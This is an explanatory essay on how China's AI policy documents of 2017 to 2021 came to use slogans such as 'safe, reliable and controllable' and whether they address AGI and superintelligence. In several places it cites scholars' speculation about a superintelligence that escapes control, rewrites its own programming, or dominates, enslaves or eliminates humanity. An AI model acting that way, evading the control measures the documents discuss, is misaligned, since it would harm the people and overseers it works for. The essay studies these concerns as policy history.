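# The Origins of China's Responsible-AI Slogans, 2017 to 2021

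## What did China's 2017 AI plan say about risk?

China's official vocabulary for governing artificial intelligence (AI) goes back to four documents issued between 2017 and 2021. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which set national goals up to 2030. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and the Beijing city government, released fifteen Beijing AI Principles. An expert committee under MOST issued eight Governance Principles in June 2019 and the 25-article Ethical Norms in September 2021. Officials still use phrases from these texts, saying that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", "responsible", "people-centred" and "for good". Only the Beijing AI Principles name artificial general intelligence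 (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual abilities) as subjects of risk research.

The four texts differ in rank. The State Council issued the AIDP (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017) as a notice to every province and ministry, with an order to carry it out conscientiously. Ministries have to act on it, but it is not a statute and puts no direct duty on companies. Within months, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had written a three-year action plan that filled in the industrial part, according to the introduction to the plan's 2018 translation by DigiChina, an American project that translates Chinese technology policy. The expert committee that published the Governance Principles (*新一代人工智能治理原则*) in June 2019 ranks lower. The committee explained at the time that it was set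 up by the AIDP implementation office, which the State Council had placed inside MOST. It can advise ministries but cannot give them orders, and BAAI's principles are not binding on anyone.

A single phrase may not mean much, even in a State Council plan. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) wrote *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* just after translating the AIDP. In it, Rogier Creemers compared the AIDP to a list for Santa. He thought some of its terms were there only to soothe feelings in a bureaucracy that runs on consensus. He added that officials had spent real political capital on the draft and that considerable resources would follow.

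### Two words with two meanings

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, so translators into English must choose between the two. In the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the translator notes that the English defaults to "security" wherever the choice is debatable. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the AIDP uses both words, sometimes for the same phrase. It translates anquan jianguan (安全监管) as "safety supervision" in one section of the fifth chapter and "security supervision" three sections later.

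"Controllable" (kekong, 可控) can refer to people's control over an AI system or to a country's control over a technology that foreigners might cut off. Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision professor and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used it both ways in a lecture to the Standing Committee of China's legislature. DigiChina translated the lecture as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). Tan told legislators that they should ensure the "secure, controllable, and reliable development" of AI, and asked for laws and an open system of supervision. He also wanted an "independent and controllable" innovation ecosystem, citing the American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE, which had exposed China's dependence on imported chips and software.

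The phrase anquan kekong (安全可控, "safe and controllable") is also ambiguous in the AIDP. It appears at the end of a sentence about leading the world in theory and holding the technological high ground, and again in a passage about jobs and social ethics. Neither mentions machines escaping their operators' control, though an English reader with AI safety in mind could read either that way.

### A plan for growth, with rules attached

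Most of the AIDP is about getting ahead in AI. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine for the economy, and it wanted China to build a first-mover advantage. The plan also covers courts, old-age care, policing and national defence. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the translators, saw the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) behind the plan. In their view, the ministry was losing influence and had strong reason to tie its other programmes to AI.

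The goals come in three steps, and each step pairs industrial targets with a target for rules.

| Year | Technology and industry | Ethics and regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's advanced countries; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some fields |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; core industry above 400 billion yuan | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; capacity to assess and control AI safety |
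| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

The 2020 target gave MOST a deadline for ethical norms, and the Governance Principles came out in 2019, before that deadline. But the plan presents rules as a way to support AI's development. Its section on law and ethics has a heading about norms that "promote the development of AI", and it appears in a chapter of support measures, alongside tax relief for start-ups and a public patent pool. The plan also calls for quick work on safety regulations for self-driving cars and service robots, so that the technology has a legal basis for rapid use.

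### The risk passages

The slogan comes from the opening chapter, where the State Council called AI a disruptive technology that might change the structure of employment, strain law and social ethics, violate personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It said the effects could reach government, economic security, social stability and global governance. Officials should therefore attach great importance to the risks, work to prevent them, and ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". DigiChina's English translation gives the second item as "legal and social theories", but the Chinese word is lunli (伦理, ethics), which is easy to confuse with lilun (理论, theory). The mistake leaves the English version of the paragraph with no mention of ethics.

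Every item on that list is a social effect of AI in use. The section on supervision, in the fifth chapter, treats risk the same way but in more detail. It calls for departments to study what AI means for national security and state secrets, and to build a mechanism for monitoring and early warning. Supervision would run from the design of algorithms through product development to use, with designers accountable for their designs. The plan also calls for heavier penalties for abuse of data, invasion of privacy and breaches of ethics, and for tests of the complexity, uncertainty and interpretability of AI systems, with a shared platform to run them on. These are serious proposals, and a regulator worried about advanced AI could use most of them.

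But under the plan, regulators should focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. By contrast, English-language writing on AI safety often uses "long-term" when discussing machines more capable than people.

The AIDP also contains a forerunner of "people-centred", though it has little to do with human control of machines. The plan uses yi renmin wei zhongxin (以人民为中心), a Communist Party formula about "the people" as a political body, in a sentence on livelihoods and welfare. Another passage refers to an AI-driven economy and society centred on the sustainable development of humanity (人类), a wider group. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2023 initiative on global AI governance (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) uses yi ren wei ben (以人为本), roughly "putting people first", without the political noun.

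### "Robot alienation"

The phrase "robot alienation" comes closer to a fear of the machines themselves. The State Council wrote that China would take an active part in global governance and strengthen research on shared international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The Chinese for "robot alienation" is jiqiren yihua (机器人异化). Jiqiren is the ordinary word for a robot. Yihua is the standard Chinese term for alienation in Marx's sense, in which something people have made becomes a power over them. It is also used more loosely to mean changing into something different in kind, usually for the worse.

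So the phrase can mean robots that come to dominate their makers or, equally, robots that depart from their intended purpose. With some strain, it can also mean people's estrangement from their work and from each other in a society full of robots. The drafters did not define it or use it again. The text does not support reading it as a statement about AGI, because the noun is "robot", the applications singled out in the section are self-driving cars and service robots, and the only task is joint study, with no date or responsible office. Loss of control is a fair guess at what somebody on the drafting team had in mind. But Creemers's warning about phrases that serve the bureaucracy applies here, and the sentence is not proof that the State Council as a body held that fear.

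The rest of the plan does not settle the matter. The Chinese text has no passage on losing control of an AI system or on a catastrophe that one might cause. The disasters it mentions are earthquakes, floods and similar events, which AI should help to detect. Two terms could mislead someone searching the text by keyword. Tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能), now the usual Chinese term for AGI, occurs once, in a box of topics for basic research. The grammar allows either "mathematical models of AGI" or "general mathematical models for AI", and DigiChina's translators chose "common AI". The characters for superintelligence (超级智能) also occur once, as part of the name of a type of large computing facility.

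The State Council did aim to surpass human ability. It wanted superhuman sensing and hybrid systems of people and machines whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and it attached no warning to either goal.

Still, the 2017 plan went further on risk than the national AI programme of May 2016, available in English as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016). The earlier document is about markets and products, from smart homes to wearable devices. Its safety provisions concern cybersecurity, privacy standards and the management of drones, and it presents AI as a way to guard neighbourhoods. The translation uses the word "risk" once, about patents, and does not mention ethics or employment. An industrial programme had little reason to cover those subjects, so officials may have discussed them elsewhere, but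 their absence shows that a national AI plan could omit them in 2016.

### What the standards bodies added

Technical bodies soon went further than the State Council. In January 2018 the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a white paper under the guidance of the national standards administration. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) is the English edition. This kind of white paper proposes future standards but is not binding. More than 30 academic and industry organisations contributed, according to DigiChina's translation (2018) of the chapter on safety and ethics.

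The paper begins with automation. Once an AI system is running, it can make decisions without further instructions from a controller, and these "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity". Nuclear technology requires expensive facilities, but anyone with the skills can build an AI product on ordinary computers, and the program's spread is hard to track. Since the usual means of control are missing, the paper turns to the aims that designers give a system. These must agree with the interests and morals of most humans, so that the algorithm still makes relatively safe decisions in unfamiliar conditions. AI researchers call this the alignment problem, and the AIDP contains nothing as specific.

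The plan also called for liability rules that divide rights and duties among developers, manufacturers, service providers and users, and for a system of compensation for harm. Liability was also its main argument for transparency, because people have to know how and why a system reached a decision before they can say who is responsible for it.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, quoted a starker line from the same white paper in its report *State of AI Safety in China*. The report was released on 23 October 2023, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #4*. The line, from section 4.5.7, concerns systems that "may constitute threats to humans" and must therefore undergo regulation and assessment. The section is part of an analysis of which standards China needed, and it refers to systems with "a direct impact on the safety of humanity and the safety of life",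 which would include self-driving cars and surgical robots.

Legislators heard a more reassuring account later that year, when Tan told them that general AI was still in its starting phase. He called the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years a popular misconception. He nonetheless praised the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 that researchers had signed, and the founding of OpenAI as signs that developed countries took regulation seriously, and he said China was lagging.

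The second white paper, on AI security, came from TC260, the national technical committee for information security standards. It is dated October 2019, but SESEC (2020), a European standards project in China, reported that it was officially released that December, with 29 companies and institutions as co-authors, including Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba. The preface cites Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo to ensure the "security, reliability, and control" of AI, which is CSET's preferred translation of the AIDP's slogan. According to Concordia AI's report, section 3.2.1.3 states that "emergence" (涌现性) in algorithms can make their workings even more opaque, and that "autonomy" can lead to algorithmic "self-improvement".

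On this evidence, Chinese standards experts knew of at least one classic part of the superintelligence argument by 2019, but they did not think such AI was close. CSET's *AI Security Standardization White Paper (2019)*, the full English text, describes AGI as self-aware AI at the human level. It says that general intelligence is "still in its infancy" and that deep learning is not a solution for reaching it. Its closing chapter, which the AGORA policy database reproduces as *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024), makes practical recommendations. It proposes a catalogue of highly dangerous AI security risks, standards for managing them, and an early-warning mechanism "as soon as possible". The State Council had called for early warning in 2017, and two years later the experts were still recommending research on how to do it.

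## How did AGI and superintelligence enter the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019?

Chinese scientists and philosophers were arguing about machines more capable than people at least four years before BAAI released its principles. The subject reached a wide public in February 2015, when a Chinese translation of a long blog post on superintelligence by the American writer Tim Urban spread on the messaging app WeChat. Wang Weilian (2015), an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether "singularity theory", the idea that machines will overtake human intelligence and radically change society, was science or junk science. He also complained about hand-drawn charts that weren't based on real data.

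Huang Tiejun, a Peking University computer scientist who later headed BAAI, wrote a 2015 article on a machine "superbrain", which the newsletter Logogram summarises in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building a machine that matched or surpassed the human brain by imitating it. Such a machine could run without rest, cooperate with others at any scale and improve itself recursively. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He was mostly hopeful and expected a superbrain to be less narrow-minded than humans, but he allowed that it might turn out to be a devil.

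Brian Tse's *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (2019) collected several such statements in English for a conference on beneficial AGI. Tse, who later founded Concordia AI, quotes Huang as saying that machines would surpass people within 15 to 30 years, "optimistically speaking". He also quotes Zhou Zhihua, one of China's leading machine-learning researchers, as saying that the arrival of "strong AI" would probably be humanity's "greatest survival crisis". Zhou also said that serious researchers who expected their work to succeed "should not touch strong AI".

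The term "strong AI" (强人工智能) has more than one meaning. Wang used it for machines whose intelligence exceeds ours. A 2016 essay, *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World"), contrasts it with "weak AI", which might pass for human in conversation without having intentions or feelings. The essay concluded that existing machines could run out of control only in the way that aircraft, dams or nuclear plants can. Whichever meaning Zhou had in mind, he was telling researchers not to pursue a whole line of work.

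Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote at length about superintelligence in an essay that Jeff Ding summarised in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, with a link to an English translation. Zhao said AI might bring "the irreversible end of humanity" (Tse's translation), or at least the end of human history. He wanted energy so plentiful that people and superintelligent machines would not compete for it, and a kind of bomb inside each AI system that would destroy it if it tried to rewrite its own programming. He also thought the problem needed a new world politics, built on the classical idea of tianxia (天下, "all under heaven"). His shorter-term worries included people's alienation from each other, which slightly supports the social reading of the AIDP's "robot alienation".

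Tse wanted to persuade his audience that cooperation with China on AGI was possible, so he had reason to quote people who took AGI seriously. He quotes Tan Tieniu calling the leap from narrow to general AI an "inevitable trend", but leaves out that Tan also dismissed talk of robot rule. Chinese opinion was split. The journal 科技导报 (2017) (*Science and Technology Review*) described two opposing sides in the debate over whether AI threatened humanity, and reported that the investor Kai-Fu Lee was more worried about economic imbalance and the global distribution of power. In the same month that the AIDP came out, the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017) (*Wenhui Bao*) printed the scholar Yu Hai's response to a lecture in Beijing by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Yu said that machines had intelligence without consciousness, and that people would not let their own creation destroy them.

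### Baidu's and Tencent's principles

Two companies had principles before BAAI did. Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, presented four at a data conference in Guizhou on 26 May 2018, according to TechNode, an English-language news site on Chinese technology. The first, in Tse's translation, is that "the highest principle for AI is safe and controllable", which uses the AIDP's phrase anquan kekong. EOS's *Baidu* (2025) lists the other three, which concern equal access to technology, helping people to learn and grow, and giving them more freedom and possibilities. None of the four deals with AGI. Baidu seems to have had its products in mind. When it joined the Partnership on AI, an international body of companies and civil-society groups, in October 2018, its main example of safety work was a report on its self-driving platform. In March 2019 Li called for government-led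 research on AI ethics, according to Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019).

Tencent, the owner of WeChat, did mention AGI. Its chairman, Pony Ma, had said that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Jason Si, the dean of Tencent's research institute, developed this into a scheme called ARCC, pronounced "ark", and compared it to Noah's Ark. The institute's page on ARCC lists four items under "controllable": effective human control, benefits that substantially outweigh the risks, a boundary on applications, and a "precautionary principle" to ensure that any future "AGI/ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) serves the interests of humanity.

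A precautionary principle normally gives people a reason to hold back when a harm is serious but uncertain, but Tencent's version sets a goal without requiring restraint. According to Tse, the company's AI laboratory had meanwhile made building AGI one of its three strategic directions. Still, Tse was already quoting the principle in January 2019, so Tencent had included superintelligence in its principles before BAAI did.

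### The study of 27 sets of principles

The closest forerunner of BAAI's wording is an academic paper, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018). Zeng Yi, a researcher on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote it in December 2018 with two colleagues from the academy's Institute of Automation. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* compared 27 sets of AI principles: 13 from academia and non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from industry. The only Chinese set was the *Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles*, from the website of Zeng's own institute. The comparison did not include Baidu's or Tencent's principles.

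The researchers chose ten topics, such as privacy, safety and accountability, and gave each a list of keywords. For the tenth topic, AGI/ASI, the keywords were "AGI" and two spellings of "superintelligence". They then expanded the lists using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Software ranked candidate words by the cosine similarity of their vectors to each keyword's, and the researchers cut off each ranking at the first word whose meaning had clearly drifted. From "fairness", for example, they added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness".

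A set of principles counted as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list, and its score was the share of the ten topics it covered. This test was generous because one passing mention of superintelligence counted as much as a chapter. Even so, most of the 27 sets had nothing on AGI or superintelligence. Zeng and his colleagues noted that a missing topic might only reflect a different emphasis.

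Zeng and colleagues ended with three recommendations. Universities and companies should do more on safety, which in their view many AI companies "have not taken seriously". People drafting AI principles should add "long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI", so that arrangements for potential risks would exist in advance. "Human-centered" principles should be replaced by "harmonious" ones that treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The acknowledgements thank a research centre of MOST, the ministry behind the AIDP, for its support under a project on the social ethics of AI. The ministry's money therefore helped fund advice to plan for superintelligence, although a research grant does not commit a ministry to the findings.

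Five months later, Zeng was the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles. The last of the fifteen principles, Long-term Planning, closely resembles the second recommendation.

| | Zeng and colleagues, December 2018 | *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Long-term strategic design" | "Long-term Planning" |
| Technologies | AGI and ASI | Augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence |
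| Risk | Arrangements in advance for "potential risks" | Continuous research on "potential risks" |
| Preparation | "Long-term planning" for a "strategic future" | "Strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial |

Zeng probably carried the idea from one text to the other, but the only evidence is the shared author and wording. Other people took part in the drafting, and some of them may also have wanted the clause. Huang had been writing about superhuman machines since 2015, and Tencent had its precaution.

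### The fifteen principles

The official English text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), divides its principles into three groups. Seven concern research and development: do good, serve humanity, be responsible, control risks, be ethical, be diverse and inclusive, and share openly. Under the three on use, users should understand the systems they operate, and affected people should give informed consent and receive education and training. The five on governance cover employment, international cooperation, rules that adapt as AI develops, detailed guidelines for particular fields, and long-term planning.

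The first principle, "Do Good", is an early form of the slogan "AI for good". Under it, developers should design AI to advance society and civilisation, support sustainable development and benefit "all mankind and the environment". This principle sets out what AI is for, and the next few set limits on it. AI should respect privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy, nobody should use it against people, and developers should keep improving its "controllability". Zeng, who led the drafting, evidently did not think of these slogans as Chinese inventions, because his November 2020 slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), credited "AI for (Social) Good" to Microsoft and "Responsible AI" to Google and the accounting firm PwC.

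### The Long-term Planning clause

The first of the clause's two sentences encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of three technologies. The second says that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI will always benefit society and nature.

"Augmented intelligence" fits oddly with AGI and superintelligence. It usually means tools that help people think, and IBM, one of the companies in the 2018 study, used similar language to play down the idea of independent machines. The list therefore ranges from a product already on sale to a machine that might never exist, and the drafters did not say which risks belonged to which. Because the clause names AGI and superintelligence, its references to them cannot be attributed to translation, as the AIDP's one possible reference to AGI can.

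The verbs are weak even for a voluntary text. "Encouraged" does not specify who should do the encouraging or who would pay, and "considered" requires only that somebody think about the matter. The clause belongs to the governance group, so its natural readers are officials and institutions, but it gives none of them a task, a budget or a deadline. A university could endorse the principles and never study superintelligence without breaking them.

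The clause does not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, and it sets no threshold at which developers should stop or slow down. Under another principle in the same group, governance should avoid hindering AI's "proper utilization". The drafters asked for "a cautious attitude" only towards promoting applications that might have huge effects on employment, so their wording shows more caution about jobs than about superintelligence.

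The drafters could have used stronger language. Tse quotes Zeng describing teaching meant to help students "prevent existential and potential risks", but only "potential" appears in the clause. The stronger language was not taboo in Chinese scholarship either. A few months after the launch, Han Shuifa (2019) wrote in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of AI") that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. Han, a philosopher at Peking University, was writing for himself, whereas Zeng needed wording that several institutions and an industry alliance would endorse. That may be why the clause is so mild, though the drafters may simply have thought that doomsday scenarios did not belong in a short set of principles.

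The encouragement had not produced much of a research field a year later. Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called AI risk research a field that urgently needed opening up. That would have been hard to say if the work were already well under way, although academics often say that their own subject needs more attention. Wang also counted strong AI among the major future risks and doubted that ethical codes or companies' self-regulation could contain them.

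### "Malicious AI race" and "optimizing symbiosis"

Another governance principle, Harmony and Cooperation, calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and countries "so as to avoid malicious AI race". OpenAI's charter of April 2018 had already warned that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and Tse opened his slides with that sentence. BAAI's version is broader and vaguer, since it does not say what the race is for or what would make it malicious. Zeng (2021) later criticised countries that feared for their lead in AI or mistakenly treated its development as a zero-sum game. That criticism concerns rivalry between states, whereas OpenAI feared that developers would skip safety work.

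The same principle refers to a philosophy of "optimizing symbiosis". In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, relayed Zeng's explanation that the idea comes from harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which forms of life evolve together instead of competing. Gal found it especially relevant to relations between people and machines. It fits the third recommendation of the 2018 paper, where Zeng and his co-authors found human-centred principles too narrow. Tencent also included "human-computer symbiosis" in its scheme, but meant that AI should enhance human wisdom and creativity.

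The person most responsible for putting superintelligence into a Chinese set of principles saw it as a danger, but he also expected people to share a society with advanced AI and wanted principles that prepared for it. This idea of symbiosis fits a little awkwardly with the second principle, under which AI research should "serve humanity". The principles do not specify whether an AGI would be a servant or a partner.

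### Launch and reception

BAAI launched the principles on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Automation, and Computing Technology) and the industry alliance AITISA endorsed them that day. *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), from the state news agency Xinhua, names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent only as members of the alliance, though they often appear in lists of endorsers. The report covers privacy, employment and inclusion, but not AGI or superintelligence.

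Many sources date the principles to 28 May, including TechNode and a reprint in a German data-protection journal (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), *Beijing AI Principles*, 2019). That is most likely the day BAAI put the text on its website, three days after the ceremony.

TechNode thought the Ministry of Science and Technology had very likely approved the Beijing AI Principles, and called them the first declaration of AI principles from China's public sector. The site found them more substantive than the principles the OECD had issued on 22 May, partly because they mentioned AGI and superintelligence, but thought they gave too little practical detail.

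Gal went further and called the long-term outlook "unique among other global principles". That is hard to reconcile with the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which were also first on the list in Zeng's own study. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the Asilomar principle on risks, under which "catastrophic or existential risks" must be subject to planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. This is stronger than BAAI's clause because it names the worst outcomes, uses "must", and ties the effort to the size of the danger. The text was also available to Chinese readers. A bilingual copy of the *Asilomar AI Principles* from a Shanghai university course even makes one line more explicit, rendering "undirected intelligence" as intelligence that humans do not control. Gal might have been right to make a narrower claim about government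 backing, since the Asilomar text came from a non-profit institute and OpenAI's charter from a laboratory, while BAAI had the support of a ministry and a city government.

TechNode also raised the most serious objection to the principles, over surveillance. The site accepted that the drafters probably wrote in good faith, but found the text hard to take seriously given how China was using AI. It cited the Skynet and Sharp Eyes camera programmes, mass surveillance of particular ethnic groups, and a state-funded 2018 paper on models that could identify a person's ethnicity. It added that almost every large Chinese technology company took part, including Alibaba, whose new system in Shanghai had 1,100 facial-recognition cameras.

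Neither Zeng nor BAAI seems to have answered this objection in public. Replying that an academy's voluntary principles do not bind the police would only have confirmed how little the text could do. The objection is strongest against the principles on privacy, freedom and informed consent, which Chinese practice already contradicted in 2019. It is weaker against the Long-term Planning clause, which asked only for research on machines that nobody had built.

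## What did the national texts of 2019 and 2021 say about advanced AI?

Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, also sat on the committee that wrote the national principles. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) set up this expert committee in early 2019 to recommend policy on AI governance and find areas for international cooperation. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) dates the committee's creation to February, while its chairman, Xue Lan, dated it to March. Xue is a public policy scholar, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University and, according to his university profile, a counsellor to the State Council.

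DigiChina lists six other members: Zeng, Huang Tiejun, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Gao Qiqi of a university of political science and law in Shanghai, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii. Zeng and Huang had both written about machines more capable than people, so the committee knew about the subject regardless of what it chose to publish.

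The committee consulted at length before publishing the Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the launch of the Beijing AI Principles. In its release notice, the committee called the principles its main task for the year and said that an online call for suggestions, repeated expert discussions and rounds of comment had produced "broad consensus". The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

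### Eight principles and the word "responsible"

The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The fifth is the most directly relevant to controlling AI. Under it, developers should keep making AI systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable until people can audit, supervise and trace them, and China should build the capacity to assess and manage AI safety.

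The first principle calls for "human-machine harmony". *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study from MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China, suggested that this phrase might show an intention to prepare society for more monitoring by AI. A simpler explanation is that the phrase came from Zeng's earlier writing, in which he argued for "harmonious" AI before the committee existed.

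The subtitle is "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence", but the Chinese adjective fuzeren (负责任, responsible) does not occur in the principles. Under the sixth principle, which comes closest, developers and users should have a strong sense of social responsibility and self-discipline, and there should be a mechanism to hold them accountable. "Responsible" therefore describes the people who develop and use an AI system, and it sets no limit on how capable the system may become.

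Zeng's 2020 slides trace "responsible AI" to Western companies, but the word "responsible" had also appeared earlier in Chinese science policy. The State Council's 2016 science and technology plan, in CSET's translation, includes the instruction to "advocate responsible research and innovation". The instruction appears in a passage on research integrity and ethics, which also advises companies to protect the environment and ensure safety but does not mention AI.

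Philosophers were applying responsible innovation to AI by 2019. Chen, Wang and Chen (2019), in *Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in China Based on Responsible Innovation*, proposed it as a framework for governing AI. Part of their case was the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to steer before people know its effects, and hard to change by the time they do. The phrase "responsible innovation" appeared again in March 2022, in joint opinions on science ethics from the Party and the State Council.

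The committee could have taken the word from any of these sources, or from the Beijing AI Principles, whose third principle is "Be Responsible". Zeng's slide is evidence of what one member associated with the phrase, and it dates from more than a year later.

### The sentence on "more advanced" AI

The national counterpart of the Long-term Planning clause is the last sentence of the eighth principle, on agile governance. There the committee called for continued efforts to research and anticipate the potential risks of "future more advanced AI" (未来更高级人工智能), and to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humankind. The rest of the principle is about keeping up with a fast-moving technology by finding risks early, improving management and applying the principles throughout a product's life.

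The two English versions differ from the Chinese and from each other. The official version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019), refers to a "higher level of AI in the future". DigiChina's translation has "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", which moves "future" from the AI to the risks and makes a later kind of AI sound like gradual improvement. An English reader could therefore miss that the committee had in mind systems that did not yet exist. DigiChina also ends the sentence with "society", where the Chinese has "humankind" (人类).

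The national text kept the Beijing AI Principles' idea of continuous research, the phrase "potential risks" and the aim that AI should always be beneficial. The committee dropped AGI, superintelligence, augmented intelligence and the "strategic designs". Long-term planning, which had its own heading in the Beijing principles, became one sentence at the end of a principle about something else.

The loss of the names matters in practice because "more advanced" sets no threshold. A ministry could satisfy the sentence by studying improved speech recognition, which would not be enough if the sentence named superintelligence. The national wording is firmer, though. BAAI's text only "encouraged" research, while the committee called for it directly and added anticipation (预判), which means forming a judgement before the risk arrives. The committee did not assign the work to anyone in particular.

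### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

The same committee published the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021 to set out the Governance Principles in more detail. The Chinese text has 25 articles, including six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. In the release notice, the committee said it had considered current concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The norms contain no equivalent of the earlier sentence on future, more advanced AI.

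Article 8 keeps part of it. Those who manage AI should study the "potential risks" of its development, monitor and assess risks, and set up an effective early-warning mechanism, which the State Council had asked for in 2017. The article also calls for "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Party term for preparing for the worst case. Its last clause is about handling "ethical risks", and the release notice suggests that the drafters meant problems people already had, though someone worried about superintelligence could still use the article.

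Article 3 of the 2021 Ethical Norms has the strongest wording on control. It states that humans should have full power to make their own decisions, that they may refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system's operation at any time, and that AI must always remain under human control. Translations differ on the right to stop a system. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives it as a right to "terminate" operations, but the Chinese verb is zhongzhi (中止), to suspend or break off. The word for terminate, 终止, is pronounced the same way. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) correctly uses "suspend", but it adds that human control should be "meaningful", a word that does not appear in the Chinese.

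Taken literally, the control requirement goes further than anything in the Beijing AI Principles. It has no exception for future systems, so a superintelligence that nobody could stop would violate it. But the surrounding rights belong to ordinary users, who can refuse a service or stop using a chatbot. *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, a report in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, interpreted the norms as protection for users, in line with Beijing's campaign against the power of large technology companies. That interpretation seems closer to what the drafters intended than the literal one.

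Article 17 supports this reading because it covers user feedback and compensation for losses, which are matters of product safety. It could matter for advanced systems too. Suppliers must monitor their AI systems, guard against systemic failure and be ready to help the relevant parties intervene, which comes close to requiring an emergency stop.

The norms are the first of the four texts to use the slogan "people-centred" (yi ren wei ben, 以人为本), which appears in their first basic requirement. The 2019 principles refer to the common well-being of humanity but do not contain the slogan. The committee also wrote "human rights" (人权) into the norms. Both English versions of the 2019 principles use "human rights" too, but the Chinese term is renlei quanyi (人类权益), the rights and interests of humankind, which is less specific. MERICS warned in 2021 that the phrase "human rights" in the Governance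 Principles did not imply liberal democratic values, and the Chinese wording gives even less reason to infer them.

Zeng is very unlikely to have chosen the slogan himself, because he had found human-centred principles too narrow. In his 2020 slides, he credited "human-centered" AI to Stanford and Japan. The committee put people at the centre and, a line later in the same paragraph, added harmony between people and machines. Another requirement makes humans the "ultimate" bearers of responsibility, which rules out blaming the machine and leaves little room for treating it as a partner with its own duties.

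The sixth basic requirement asks people to see ethical problems objectively and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks. The wording is balanced, but Chinese officials had heard much more about exaggeration than about underestimation. In his 2018 lecture, Tan had warned legislators that misconceptions such as robot rule would harm AI's development. At the launch of the 2019 principles, Li Renhan said AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" (Zhang, 2019, *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*). Li wanted regulators to leave room for exploration and growth.

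| | AIDP, 2017 | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Governance Principles, June 2019 | Ethical Norms, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence | No clear mention | Both, as subjects of risk research | No | No |
| Future risk | Social ethics as the long-term focus | Continuous research "encouraged" | Research and anticipation for "future more advanced AI" | "Potential risks" of AI's development; early warning |
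| Human control | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" | Better "controllability" | Better controllability; audit and supervision | AI always under human control; right to suspend it |
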